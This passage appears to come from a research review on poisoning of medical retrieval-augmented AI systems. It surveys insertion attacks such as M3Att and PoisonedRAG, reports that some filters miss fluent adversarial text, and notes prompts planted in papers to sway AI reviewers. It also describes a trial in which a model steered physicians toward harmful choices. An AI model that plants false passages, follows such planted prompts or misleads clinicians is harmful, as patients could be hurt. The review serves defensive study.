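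For the same reason, Lee and colleagues' other comparison provides little evidence on whether retrieved text is safer than a malicious instruction in the user's question. Such instructions gave a CHER₃ of 64% or more in all 13 models in their main test, but the cases in that test are all about medication and emergencies.

Medical training did not protect the models. Five of the six medically trained models had a CHER₃ above 20% whether or not unreadable grades counted against them. The sixth, MedGemma-27B, had a rate of 26.6% when those grades counted against it and 3.1% when they did not. Several of the six are older and built on weaker base models, so medical training may not be the cause of their high rates. Larger models did not always do better either, since Llama-3.1-70B did worse than the 8-billion-parameter version.

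The grades are uncertain. Two other language models graded the same answers to the cases with retrieved text, and they agreed with the main grader about 75 to 79% of the time on whether an answer was seriously harmful. When the question contained malicious instructions, the main grader found serious harm in about 60% of Qwen-2.5-72B's answers, while two alternative graders found none. Two physicians agreed well with each other on a sample of 300 answers, but Lee and colleagues note that this check did not calibrate the automatic grader. The percentages are therefore better for roughly comparing models than for estimating how often patients would be harmed.

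GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Lee and colleagues added in July 2026, gave no seriously harmful answers in 64 cases each. With so few cases, the true rate could still be almost 5%. The grader also marked about 80% of each model's answers as refusals. For GPT-5.5, 81.2% of answers were marked as refusals and 40.6% were graded 2 or higher, so at least about 22% were both. Some of the misleading answers may have declined to make a recommendation without clearly rejecting the false update.

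The GPT-5.5 result is the most recent evidence, and it does not conflict with GPT-5's score of 2.6% in Amirshahi and colleagues' test, because the tests differed. GPT-5 had only a false document to read, and any wrong answer counted against it, whereas GPT-5.5 also had the genuine evidence and was scored on CHER₃, which counts only serious harm. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may recognise false text more often.

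### Clinical language

False text in a medical corpus may also be more convincing than the same claim on a web forum because of how it is written. Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested this in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in early 2026. According to Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support*, they gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical claims, and the models accepted the claims about a third of the time. The rate was about 9% for claims written in a casual Reddit style and 46% for claims in formal clinical notes. A Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), also says there were 20 models. The researchers' institution mentions only nine leading models and more than a million prompts, perhaps because it describes part of the study.

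Mount Sinai's account, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, explains where the prompts came from. The clinical notes were real hospital discharge summaries with one invented recommendation added, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus. The casual claims were common health myths collected from Reddit. Physicians also wrote 300 short clinical scenarios. The researchers presented each case both neutrally and in more leading or emotional language.

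These results matter for retrieval because PubMed abstracts, StatPearls articles and textbooks are all written in clinical language, so a false abstract would naturally have the more persuasive style. If a similar difference applies to retrieved text, the tests with web pages could understate how readily a model accepts a false claim from a medical corpus.

The gap between 9% and 46% may not be due to style alone, however. Live Science describes the same claim worded two ways, but according to Mount Sinai, the discharge notes and the Reddit posts contained different claims. Popular myths often have published rebuttals that a model may have learned in training, but a recommendation invented for the study would have none. The one false sentence in a discharge note also appears among accurate details about a real patient, which may make it harder to notice. A false claim in an otherwise sound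 abstract could be hard to notice for the same reason.

Accounts of the study differ on whether citing an authority makes models more likely to accept a false claim. Live Science reports that models became more sceptical of a claim when the prompt said that a senior clinician endorsed it. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, another summary, states that appeals to authority increased acceptance in the combined results, although most other fallacious arguments reduced it. The second account is more specific about the statistics and is probably more reliable. It adds that larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, with exceptions.

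The study did not test retrieval. The false claim was in the text the model had to work on, and no retrieved passage contradicted it.

### Whether clinicians would notice

The person who reads a wrong answer may still reject it. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how well physicians resist bad advice. The 225 participants, from 42 countries, all had expertise in neurocritical care and made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases from that field. Each used the same AI model under two conditions without knowing it. In one, the researchers had instructed the model to steer the physician towards harmful choices, and in the other towards correct ones.

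| Result | Model steering towards correct choices | Model steering towards harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two in the trial said they suspected systematic steering.

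The trial probably overstates the effect of a single false passage, because a model instructed to mislead can adapt its arguments to a physician's doubts over a whole conversation. Without such instructions, a model that has read a false abstract may drop the claim when the physician questions it or when a second search finds better evidence. The trial is more informative about detection. If specialists seldom notice when a model has been instructed to mislead them, they are unlikely to notice one wrong statement among many correct ones from an otherwise helpful model.

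A careful physician could also open the source that the answer cites. Being able to check sources is one of the main arguments for RAG, but it protects the reader only if a false source looks false. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Twenty physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals each read four abstracts written by GPT-5, half of them with intentionally false claims. The physicians said they would act on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts (78%) and 23 of the 40 false ones (57%).

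The physicians gave true and false abstracts similar scores for accuracy, precision, structure and grammar. Two physicians also gave 100 generated passages from MPIB an average plausibility score of 4.19 out of 5. In both cases, the readers did not have the underlying data or other papers to compare, which a physician checking a surprising claim could look up.

Yesil writes that doctors accepted false abstracts almost as often as true ones. The difference was 20 percentage points, which is larger than "almost as often" suggests, but with only 80 ratings it could be due to chance. Doctors were 1.35 times as likely to act on a true abstract as on a false one, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.85, which includes 1, the value for no difference.

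Even if the 20-point difference is real, it provides little protection. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the abstracts a physician reads is false. If the physician acts on 78% of the true ones and 57% of the false ones, about 1 in 134 of the abstracts acted on would be false, so reading the abstracts removes only about a quarter of the risk. But the study measured what physicians said they would do, and in practice many would look for a second source before changing a patient's treatment.

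## False and fraudulent papers found in the literature and in AI answers

GPT-5 wrote the false abstracts that the German physicians read, and they were never published. Outside such tests, much false material has entered medical journals, and some has reached the public through chatbots. But there appears to be no public record of anyone planting text in a medical retrieval corpus to harm its users. The closest documented case is a Swedish researcher's experiment with a nonexistent disease.

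### An invented eyelid disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a condition called bixonimania to see whether language models would filter out misinformation. The supposed disease turns the eyelids pink after too much exposure to blue light. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts about it on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*.

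The team left many signs that the papers were fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), includes the words "this entire paper is made up" in its results section and an acknowledgement to a professor with a laboratory on the USS Enterprise. Other signs require some knowledge of the subject to notice. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), sorts participants into skin types with letters such as Q and Z, but the Fitzpatrick scale it refers to has six types, numbered I to VI.

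| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | A blog post on Medium introduces bixonimania |
| April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini describe it as a real condition |
| 26 April 2024 | The server posts the first preprint, submitted on 15 April |
| 6 May 2024 | The server posts the second preprint |
| 27 November 2024 | *Cureus* publishes a paper that mentions bixonimania |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts that paper |
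| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The server withdraws the second preprint |

Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* (2024) had been online for 23 months when it was withdrawn. The withdrawal date comes from the server's notice on the paper. Smithsonian magazine reports that the server took down both papers.

### Blog posts before preprints

The first preprint was public for only the last five days of April 2024, so any chatbot answer from earlier that month must have drawn on the blog posts. Smithsonian magazine gives the month of the Copilot and Gemini answers but not the day, and the dates alone therefore don't show whether those answers came before the preprint. Osmanovic Thunström's account supports the blogs as a source. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she recalls noticing immediately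 that the systems had picked up both the blogs and the preprints. She had expected that a few blog posts would not be enough.

She attributes the results mainly to training data, especially Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Live web search is a more likely explanation for the April answers. Developers collect training text months before they release a model, so a chatbot in use that month is unlikely to have trained on a post from mid-March. Copilot and Gemini could both search the web. If they did so here, the blog post served as the inserted passage, and the admission check was Medium's requirements for opening an account.

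The invented name also made the team's pages easy to retrieve. A question about bixonimania contains a word that, in April 2024, appeared almost nowhere else, and no genuine text on the subject existed to outrank or contradict those pages. A false passage has little competition on any thinly covered topic, and this is an extreme case, so it provides little evidence of how a false claim would fare on a subject such as heart attacks.

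When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids without naming the disease, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. She does not report how many conversations she tried or what share ended this way, so the experiment provides no success rate to compare with those from insertion experiments.

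Several chatbots began to give correct answers after *Nature*'s report. Their developers may have intervened, but the publicity also produced many pages describing the disease as a hoax, which now compete with the original texts. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result in their benchmark by adding correct texts about each targeted question. A false claim about a real drug would get this kind of publicity only if somebody noticed it.

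### From a preprint into a medical journal

The two preprints could not have entered PubMed directly, because the National Library of Medicine takes preprints from four servers and the team posted its papers on Preprints.org, which is not one of them. The name of the disease got into the medical literature because other researchers cited it.

Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, examined 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. In one sentence of their discussion, they call bixonimania an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light and cite the second preprint. Their reference list includes the preprint's title, which ends with "An RCT with an r-BS design". Neither they nor the journal's reviewers and editors caught the error, though nothing in the paper suggests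 an intention to deceive, and its findings do not depend on the sentence.

The paper's PubMed record, number 39735093, contains the abstract, which does not mention bixonimania. A corpus of PubMed abstracts like MedRAG's would therefore have included nothing about the disease from this paper, whatever the date of the copy. A corpus of full articles from PubMed Central would have included the sentence about the disease, possibly in its own snippet, far from the reference that reveals the joke.

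Full articles supply details that abstracts leave out, but they also include passing remarks, which reviewers probably examine less closely than a paper's main result. The *Cureus* sentence is only one example.

Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation in a peer-reviewed journal made the models treat the disease as more credible. That would fit Omar and colleagues' finding that models accept false claims more often in clinical notes than in casual posts. But she does not report comparing answers from before and after the paper came out, so her experiment cannot separate the journal's influence from that of the earlier pages.

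### References to papers that do not exist

Papers rarely cite hoaxes, but citations of nonexistent papers have become much more common since language models came into use. Two groups have counted these citations in PubMed Central.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The audit found that about 1 in 277 PubMed-indexed papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited at least one paper that did not exist, up from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 and 1 in 458 in 2025. The team looked up each reference in several databases and used AI to separate invented references from real ones that had, for example, an abbreviated title.

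In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) statistically estimated how many references are invented. They searched for each cited title in two large indexes of research, used a language model to set aside references to non-academic sources and clean up badly parsed titles, and then tried Google Scholar. Some titles remained unmatched even in papers from before ChatGPT, because of formatting errors and gaps in the indexes, so Zhao and colleagues used the earlier rate of unmatched titles as a baseline and counted only the rise above it. This method cannot identify which references are invented.

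| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from PubMed Central | About 2.5 million, January 2023 to February 2026 | 374,807, a 10% sample from 2020 to 2025 |
| References checked | 97.1 million with a DOI or PubMed number | 19.2 million |
| Result | 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers | 0.27% of references invented by August 2025 |

The two results differ by a factor of about 27, much more than they appear to. The papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, according to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*.

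Part of the gap probably comes from what each group checked. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) puts the *Lancet* audit's total at 125.6 million references, so Topaz and colleagues left out about 28 million that had no identifier. Invented references may be especially common among those. Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high if authors in 2025 cited more real works that the indexes did not yet include. The true rate is likely between the two. Both groups date the steepest rise to mid-2024.

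Zhao and colleagues also provide a rare measurement of how well journals screen papers. They traced 2,241 preprints with unmatched references from the biology server bioRxiv to the versions that journals later published. After peer review and editing, 85.3% of the invented references remained. Reviewers seldom look up every reference, so this does not mean that they would miss 85% of false clinical claims. But anyone can check a reference in a minute, while reviewers usually cannot check whether the patients in a trial existed.

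Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged were still in the literature without a correction.

Most of these references probably result from carelessness. Zhao and colleagues found them spread thinly over many papers, with little growth in the number of papers where at least half of the references had no match. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes one exception, a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were invented. It also cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers from the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing.

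A sentence that cites an invented reference may still be true, and PubMed abstracts rarely contain references. For a corpus of abstracts, the audits are therefore useful mainly as evidence of how little checking some papers receive. Invented references affect a full-text corpus more directly, because a snippet may attribute a treatment claim to a study that does not exist.

### Paper mills and prompts for reviewers

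Paper mills are businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts, or places on their author lists, to researchers who need publications. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a text classifier on the titles and abstracts of papers that journals had retracted as paper-mill products. The classifier flagged almost 10% of about 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024 because their wording resembled that of known mill papers. This figure is not a count of fraudulent papers, since some honest authors write in the same formulaic way.

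*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, efficient, and growing rapidly* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill papers was doubling every year and a half, while the number of all papers took about 15 years to double. It also estimated that journals would eventually retract only about a quarter of the suspected papers. Predatory journals are harder to count because lists of them are disputed.

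Paper mill customers want a publication for their CVs and don't care whether a chatbot repeats the result, but the papers can still do harm in a retrieval corpus. Many of them report on the role of one gene or molecule in one type of cancer, a subject so narrow that few genuine abstracts cover it. A system answering a question on that subject could retrieve the fabricated abstract for the same reason that chatbots found bixonimania.

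Some authors have deliberately put instructions to language models in their papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes prompts for AI reviewers that appeared in published papers. These prompts were aimed at peer review and would have little effect on a medical answer. However, they got past the journals' checks, and an instruction to a model that answers patients' questions could too.

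### One false abstract among millions

Nobody knows how much a single fabricated abstract of this kind changes what people or programs conclude from the literature, but one experiment gives some idea of what could happen. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*), Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested how machine-written abstracts affect a medical knowledge graph, a network that software builds by reading papers and recording which drugs, diseases and genes they connect. Researchers use such graphs to look for new uses of existing drugs.

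The graph in the experiment came from 3.8 million papers. For each test, Yang, Xu and colleagues chose a drug and a disease and had a language model write one abstract that connected them. They added the abstract to the real papers and checked how highly the graph then ranked the drug for that disease. In 71.3% of the pairs, a single abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 into the top ten.

The abstracts read like ordinary research, so in that respect they are closer to a realistic attack than the passages that Xian and colleagues made by repeating the user's question. But here too, the researchers assumed that an attacker could get text into the data. They added the abstracts directly, without submitting them to a journal. A knowledge graph also differs from a retrieval corpus in that it reduces each paper to a few connections, and for a rarely studied pair, one new connection can greatly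 change the ranking. A language model that reads the retrieved abstracts can at least compare what they report. The researchers did not test whether anyone would act on the new ranking.

### Retracted papers in old copies

Journals retract some false papers, but slowly. *Cureus* took 16 months to retract the paper that cited bixonimania, even though the case was unusually clear. Anyone who copied PubMed Central during those months would have received its sentence about bixonimania with no warning.

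PubMed keeps the abstracts of retracted papers, so a system whose copy lacks the retraction label has to find the journal's notice to identify the paper as retracted. The notice is a separate record, and the retriever may return the paper without it. This is especially likely with MedRAG's corpus because it includes only records with abstracts, and many retraction notices have none. Full text can also lack the warning. NCBI's plain text of Banchhor and colleagues' article has no retraction mark, either because the copy predates the retraction or because the mark is outside the article's text.

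Regular updates shorten the delay but don't remove it. If a developer refreshes a corpus once a year and keeps the labels, a retraction reaches the system six months late on average. For the *Cureus* paper, a further six months would have brought the total to 22 months.

MedRAG's copy of PubMed probably contains the abstracts of many papers that were retracted in 2023, with nothing to mark them as retracted. Publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers that year, a record at the time, according to a count by *Nature*. Most had appeared in the years just before and came from Hindawi, a publisher where paper mills had exploited special issues. The copy's file names suggest that it dates from December 2022, after most of these papers were published but before they were retracted.

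A model is unlikely to recognise a retracted paper from its text. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models wrongly answered no in 82% to 88% of cases. Even when they answered correctly, their reasons were often wrong. They made only 28 false claims of retraction in a set of 34,070 sound articles.

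A MedRAG snippet also gives the model only a title and an abstract. Thelwall's test was easier than real use because the retractions were prominent enough that they could have appeared in the models' training data, and because he asked about retraction directly. A patient's question about a treatment does not prompt the model to consider whether the journal has retracted the evidence. The models he tested had no internet access, and a model that looks up each paper could do much better.

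Systems that search the literature sometimes cite retracted papers. In 2025 *MIT Technology Review* asked four AI research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, and none of the tools mentioned a retraction. Because the questions came from these papers, the tools were far more likely to find them than they would be with an ordinary question. The range from 5 to 18 still suggests that the choice of sources and search methods affects how many retracted papers a tool cites.

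### Clinics that sell stem-cell treatments

Chatbots that search the web may cite companies selling treatments as well as retracted journal papers. Jeremy Snyder and colleagues at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots whether stem cells help with autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. Clinics in several countries sell stem-cell treatments for these conditions without good evidence that they work. The university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that the chatbots answered 540 queries with 5,025 links. Of these links, 23.4% led to for-profit businesses that sell treatments to consumers, 3.7% to government and other public bodies, and 49.1% to research institutions.

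The share of commercial links varied enormously.

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

All six systems had the same questions and equal access to the clinics' pages. The differences must therefore come from how each system searches, which sites it prioritises and what its model cites. This is encouraging evidence that a developer can reduce exposure even when anyone can add to the corpus. The table doesn't show which of these factors caused the differences, and a low share of commercial links does not guarantee that the other links were good.

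About 17% of the commercial links went to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, an autism therapy that does not involve stem cells. Snyder and colleagues believe that these clinics created pages about stem cells purely to appear in more searches. That is reasonable, but a clinic for autistic children might also write about stem cells because parents keep asking about them.

If they are right, some of these pages nearly meet the definition of an adversarial passage, since their owners wrote them to be retrieved. Some may also mislead. Snyder says many of the stem-cell businesses make unsupported claims, but the study counted links and did not measure how often chatbots repeated such claims. An answer could cite a clinic's page while warning against the treatment. The owners were probably aiming at ordinary search engines, which businesses have tried to influence for decades, and reached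 the chatbots as a side effect.

A corpus limited to PubMed, StatPearls and textbooks would exclude these pages, but it could still include a journal article in which a clinic's staff report excellent results in their own patients.

### Deliberate attacks on medical corpora

None of these cases is a malicious attack on a medical retrieval corpus. Osmanovic Thunström meant her text to be found and repeated, but she consulted physicians and patients about avoiding harm and released it on the open web without targeting a particular system. Researchers use paper mills to get published, and the clinics are trying to attract customers.

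The lack of a known attack is weak evidence that none has happened. To detect one, the operator of a medical system would need to record which snippets the model received for each answer and then find the false one. Outsiders cannot see those records. The bixonimania hoax contained a joke in almost every section, and *Cureus* still took 16 months to retract a paper that cited it. A false paper that had no jokes and altered the dose of a real drug would be much harder to notice.

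The cases show that false text can pass each kind of admission check, from a blog host's to a peer-reviewed journal's. They cannot give a value for P(enter), the chance that a given attempt succeeds, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. Journals do not publish the fabricated papers they reject, and the audits count only what got through. Zhao and colleagues' 85.3% is the closest figure to an entry rate, because they knew what the preprints contained before the journals received them. But it applies to references that most authors probably did not know were false, in papers that were otherwise good enough to publish.

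## Tests of filters, source limits and human review

Journals and preprint servers let some false papers through, so a developer who wants more protection has to add further checks. Researchers have tested several, mostly on passages they had inserted themselves. A useful check catches adversarial passages without removing much sound text, but many of the tests measure only how well it catches adversarial passages.

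### A distance test for incoming documents

Xian and colleagues built a detector for the kind of passage they had inserted into medical corpora. In their scenario, a company collects documents from public websites and screens each one before adding it to its corpus. The company chooses the questions it wants to protect and gathers clean documents related to them. The detector then measures how far a new document's embedding is from the embeddings of the clean ones.

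Ordinary distance works poorly here because clean embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. The detector therefore uses a form of Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to a difference in a direction where clean documents vary widely:

s(x) = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the new document's embedding and m is the average embedding of the clean documents. S is the covariance matrix of the clean documents' embeddings, which records how much they vary in each direction and how those variations are related. A high score means the document is unusual.

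Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the embeddings of the clean documents have an average of (0, 0) and a variance of 4 in the first number and 0.25 in the second.

| Document | Embedding | Squared ordinary distance | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 9 | 9 / 4 = 2.25 |
| B | (0, 2) | 4 | 4 / 0.25 = 16 |

Document B is closer to the average, but it scores much higher because clean documents rarely differ in that direction.

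Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. With a limited set of clean documents, some estimated variances are close to zero, and dividing by them makes the score unstable. Xian and colleagues stabilise S by mixing the measured covariance with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction. In the example, giving that matrix a weight of 10% lowers B's score from 16 to about 9 and hardly changes A's. Too much mixing turns the score back into ordinary distance. In their tests, detection fell from 99% with almost no mixing to between 95% and 98% with a weight of 20%.

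The detector flags any document that scores above the 95th percentile of the clean documents. It caught more than 98% of the adversarial passages in the medical tests and more than 95% of those made with Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG attack.

A simpler check, based on the embedding's norm (its length as a vector), caught fewer than half of the inserted passages with MedCPT and SPECTER but more than 95% with Contriever. Xian and colleagues suggest that Contriever gives longer texts embeddings with larger norms, and the inserted passages differed in length from the clean documents. An attacker could probably avoid this check by writing passages of typical length.

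The choice of cut-off can also change the result greatly. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tried a norm check with Contriever on general questions, flagging only texts whose norm exceeded the highest among 1,000 random clean ones. With this strict cut-off, the check wrongly flagged no more than 2% of clean texts, but it missed at least 78% of the adversarial texts in each of nine attacks.

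### A million false alarms

A cut-off at the 95th percentile flags 5% of the clean documents used to set it. If the same rate held for MedRAG's 23.9 million PubMed abstracts, the detector would flag about 1.2 million clean ones. Suppose the corpus also contained 100 inserted passages and the detector caught them all. Their share of the flagged texts would be

100 / (100 + 1,195,000) ≈ 0.008%

A reviewer would have to read about 12,000 flagged texts for each inserted passage. At one minute per text, reading them all would take about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work. Deleting them unread would remove nearly ten times as many snippets as the Textbooks corpus contains.

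A stricter cut-off would help if it still caught the inserted passages, as this table assumes.

| False alarm rate | Clean abstracts flagged | Inserted passages' share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,195,000 | 0.008% |
| 1% | 239,000 | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 23,900 | 0.4% |
| 0.0004% | 96 | 51% |

Xian and colleagues' plots show a clear gap between clean and inserted passages, so a stricter cut-off may be possible, but the researchers report detection rates only for the 95th percentile. A developer would also need hundreds of thousands of clean documents to estimate a false alarm rate as low as the one in the last row.

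The 5% rate may underestimate false alarms across PubMed as a whole. It describes clean documents related to the protected questions, and Xian and colleagues did not measure false alarms across the full database. An abstract on plant biology, for example, could be flagged only because it lies far from a set of documents about heart disease.

Screening less text reduces false alarms to a manageable number. If PubMed gains a million abstracts a year, screening only the new ones at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 140 false alarms a day, which a small team could read. A system could also screen only the 32 snippets that MedRAG retrieves for a question. It would lose an average of 1.6 clean snippets per question, which nobody would need to review. The 5% estimate is more plausible for retrieved snippets because they resemble the clean documents used to set the cut-off.

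### Passages that do not repeat the question

Xian and colleagues' passages start with a question. Questions tend to have different embeddings from textbook paragraphs and abstracts, and the detector relies on this difference. A false abstract in the usual journal style would probably have an embedding similar to a genuine one's, and changing one dose in a genuine abstract would hardly alter its score. The PoisonedRAG result doesn't show whether the detector would catch such abstracts, because those passages also begin with the target question or text derived from it.

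M3Att, an attack that Yang and colleagues published at the ACL language-technology conference in July 2026, uses less conspicuous text. It targets systems that retrieve medical images together with their written reports. The researchers made small, clinically plausible changes to the reports and altered the paired images so that the system would retrieve the pairs for many patients. The search compares images, so the text does not need to repeat a question.

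They then tested seven automatic filters on chest X-rays. The table shows the percentage of searches that returned at least one altered pair.

| Filter removes | In the top 1 | In the top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.6 | 75.9 |
| Images in very dense or very sparse groups | 30.9 | 72.9 |
| Texts in very dense or very sparse groups | 33.3 | 75.9 |
| Pairs whose image and text match poorly | 29.9 | 57.9 |
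| Texts with unusual wording | 30.7 | 74.1 |
| Outliers among the retrieved items | 29.6 | 74.1 |
| Items with very high match scores | 25.2 | 70.4 |
| Items with low match scores | 32.6 | 73.2 |

Yang and colleagues say that the first three filters left the success rate largely unchanged. That is a fair description of most results in the table, but comparing each image with its text lowered the top 5 rate by 18 points. That filter cannot be used on a text-only corpus. Yang and colleagues do not report how many genuine pairs each filter removed.

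The wording filter uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it fails against fluent writing. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a perplexity filter missed every adversarial text in all nine attacks on one general question set.

Yang and colleagues did not test Xian and colleagues' detector, but their own outlier filter, which works on a similar principle, achieved very little. This is a reason to doubt that the detector's near-perfect results would hold for well-disguised text.

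### Screening by human readers

Yang and colleagues also asked two volunteer PhD candidates in medicine to find altered reports in a pool of 200 medical texts. They scored the readers by F1, which combines the share of altered texts found with the share of flags that were right:

F1 = 2 × altered texts caught / (texts flagged + altered texts in the pool)

The readers' average F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.49 when 10% of the texts were altered and 0.09 when 1% were. Yang and colleagues conclude that experts struggle to pick out altered texts, especially when there are few.

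However, most of the decline could be a base-rate effect. For example, a reader with constant skill might always catch half of the altered texts and wrongly flag 10% of the clean ones.

| Altered texts among 200 | Reported F1 | Reader with constant skill | Flagging every text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

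This imaginary reader's scores fall much as the volunteers' scores do. With two altered texts in the pool, the reader catches one and wrongly flags about 20 clean texts. The low score at 1% therefore does not show that the volunteers became worse at spotting alterations. Yang and colleagues do not report how many altered texts the volunteers caught or how many clean ones they flagged, which would be more useful than the score for planning a review.

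The test is small, and PhD candidates may do worse than experienced radiologists. Yang and colleagues describe a pool of texts but do not mention showing the readers the X-rays, which might have exposed some of the changes. A journal reviewer can examine the full paper, and a developer could also give reviewers other studies for comparison.

One person reading PubMed's 23.9 million abstracts at one minute each would need about 200 years of full-time work, so human review is practical only for small collections such as the 123 cardiology documents.

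### Limiting sources by trust

A developer can admit only sources with strong checks instead of judging each text. This lowers P(enter), the probability that adversarial text enters the corpus. Insertion experiments do not measure this probability, but the amount of text each source limit removes is easy to calculate.

| Limit on MedCorp or PubMed | Text lost | Route that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Wikipedia out of MedCorp | 55% of snippets | Journals, preprints, StatPearls and textbooks |
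| Leave out Wikipedia and PubMed | 99% of snippets | StatPearls' and the textbooks' own authors |
| Keep only MEDLINE records in PubMed | About 9% of records, by Williamson and Minter's 2017 count | Any journal that MEDLINE accepts |

Excluding Wikipedia is the easiest source limit to justify, because almost anyone can edit it and GPT-3.5 scored only about two points lower on MIRAGE with PubMed alone than with all of MedCorp. Limiting the corpus to MEDLINE would also exclude preprints and the journals that reach PubMed only through PMC, but it would not exclude a fabricated trial published in a journal that MEDLINE indexes.

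Using only StatPearls and textbooks protects best against a single fraudulent paper, but it excludes most research on rare conditions. For those conditions, the developer has to either accept a source with weaker checks or go without one.

A less restrictive option is to keep every source but rank the trusted ones higher. This would help with a common disease, where trusted text could push a false abstract out of the results. It would do little for a subject that trusted sources do not cover, such as the invented disease bixonimania.

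### Removing retracted papers

A retraction filter drops any paper that the National Library of Medicine has marked as retracted. This removes very little of the corpus. Publishers retracted about 10,000 papers in 2023, a record, but even that number is equal to only 0.04% of MedRAG's abstracts.

The clearest sign that filtering out retracted papers helps comes from *MIT Technology Review*'s 2025 test of AI research tools. Consensus initially cited 18 of 21 retracted papers. It then began using retraction data from several sources, and when the magazine retested it on the same papers that August, it cited five. Changes to the tool's search or model may also have contributed, and the five remaining citations show that combining several lists still left gaps.

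A retraction filter can exclude a paper only after a journal has retracted it. Richardson, Hong and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of suspected paper-mill papers will never be retracted. Thelwall found that models seldom recognise a retracted paper from its title and abstract, so developers also have to keep retraction labels in the corpus and update them.

### Ranking by accuracy as well as relevance

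In *Enhancing Health Information Retrieval with RAG by Prioritizing Topical Relevance*, Upadhyay and Viviani (2025) supplemented the usual relevance score with a score for agreement with published research.

Their system first searches PubMed Central and selects the ten sentences that best match the question. A language model summarises them in 64 words, with references. The system then compares each candidate document with this summary. Its accuracy score F combines stance, meaning how far the document supports the summary, with the similarity of their embeddings:

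F = 0.65 × stance + 0.35 × similarity

The final score combines F with topicality T, which comes from BM25:

score = 0.45 × T + 0.55 × F

Suppose all the scores run from 0 to 1. A page that repeats the question might have a topicality of 0.9 but a stance of 0.1, because it contradicts the research. With a similarity of 0.8, its final score is 0.59. A less closely matched page with a topicality of 0.7, a stance of 0.9 and the same similarity scores 0.79, so it ranks above the false page, which BM25 alone would have put first.

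Upadhyay and Viviani tested the system on web pages about 50 medical conditions and on news about COVID-19. The table gives a combined measure of relevance and credibility for the top ten results, where higher is better.

| Ranking method | Medical web pages | COVID-19 news |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.192 | 0.205 |
| Best earlier method tested | 0.232 | 0.246 |
| New method, with Llama 3 | 0.270 | 0.272 |

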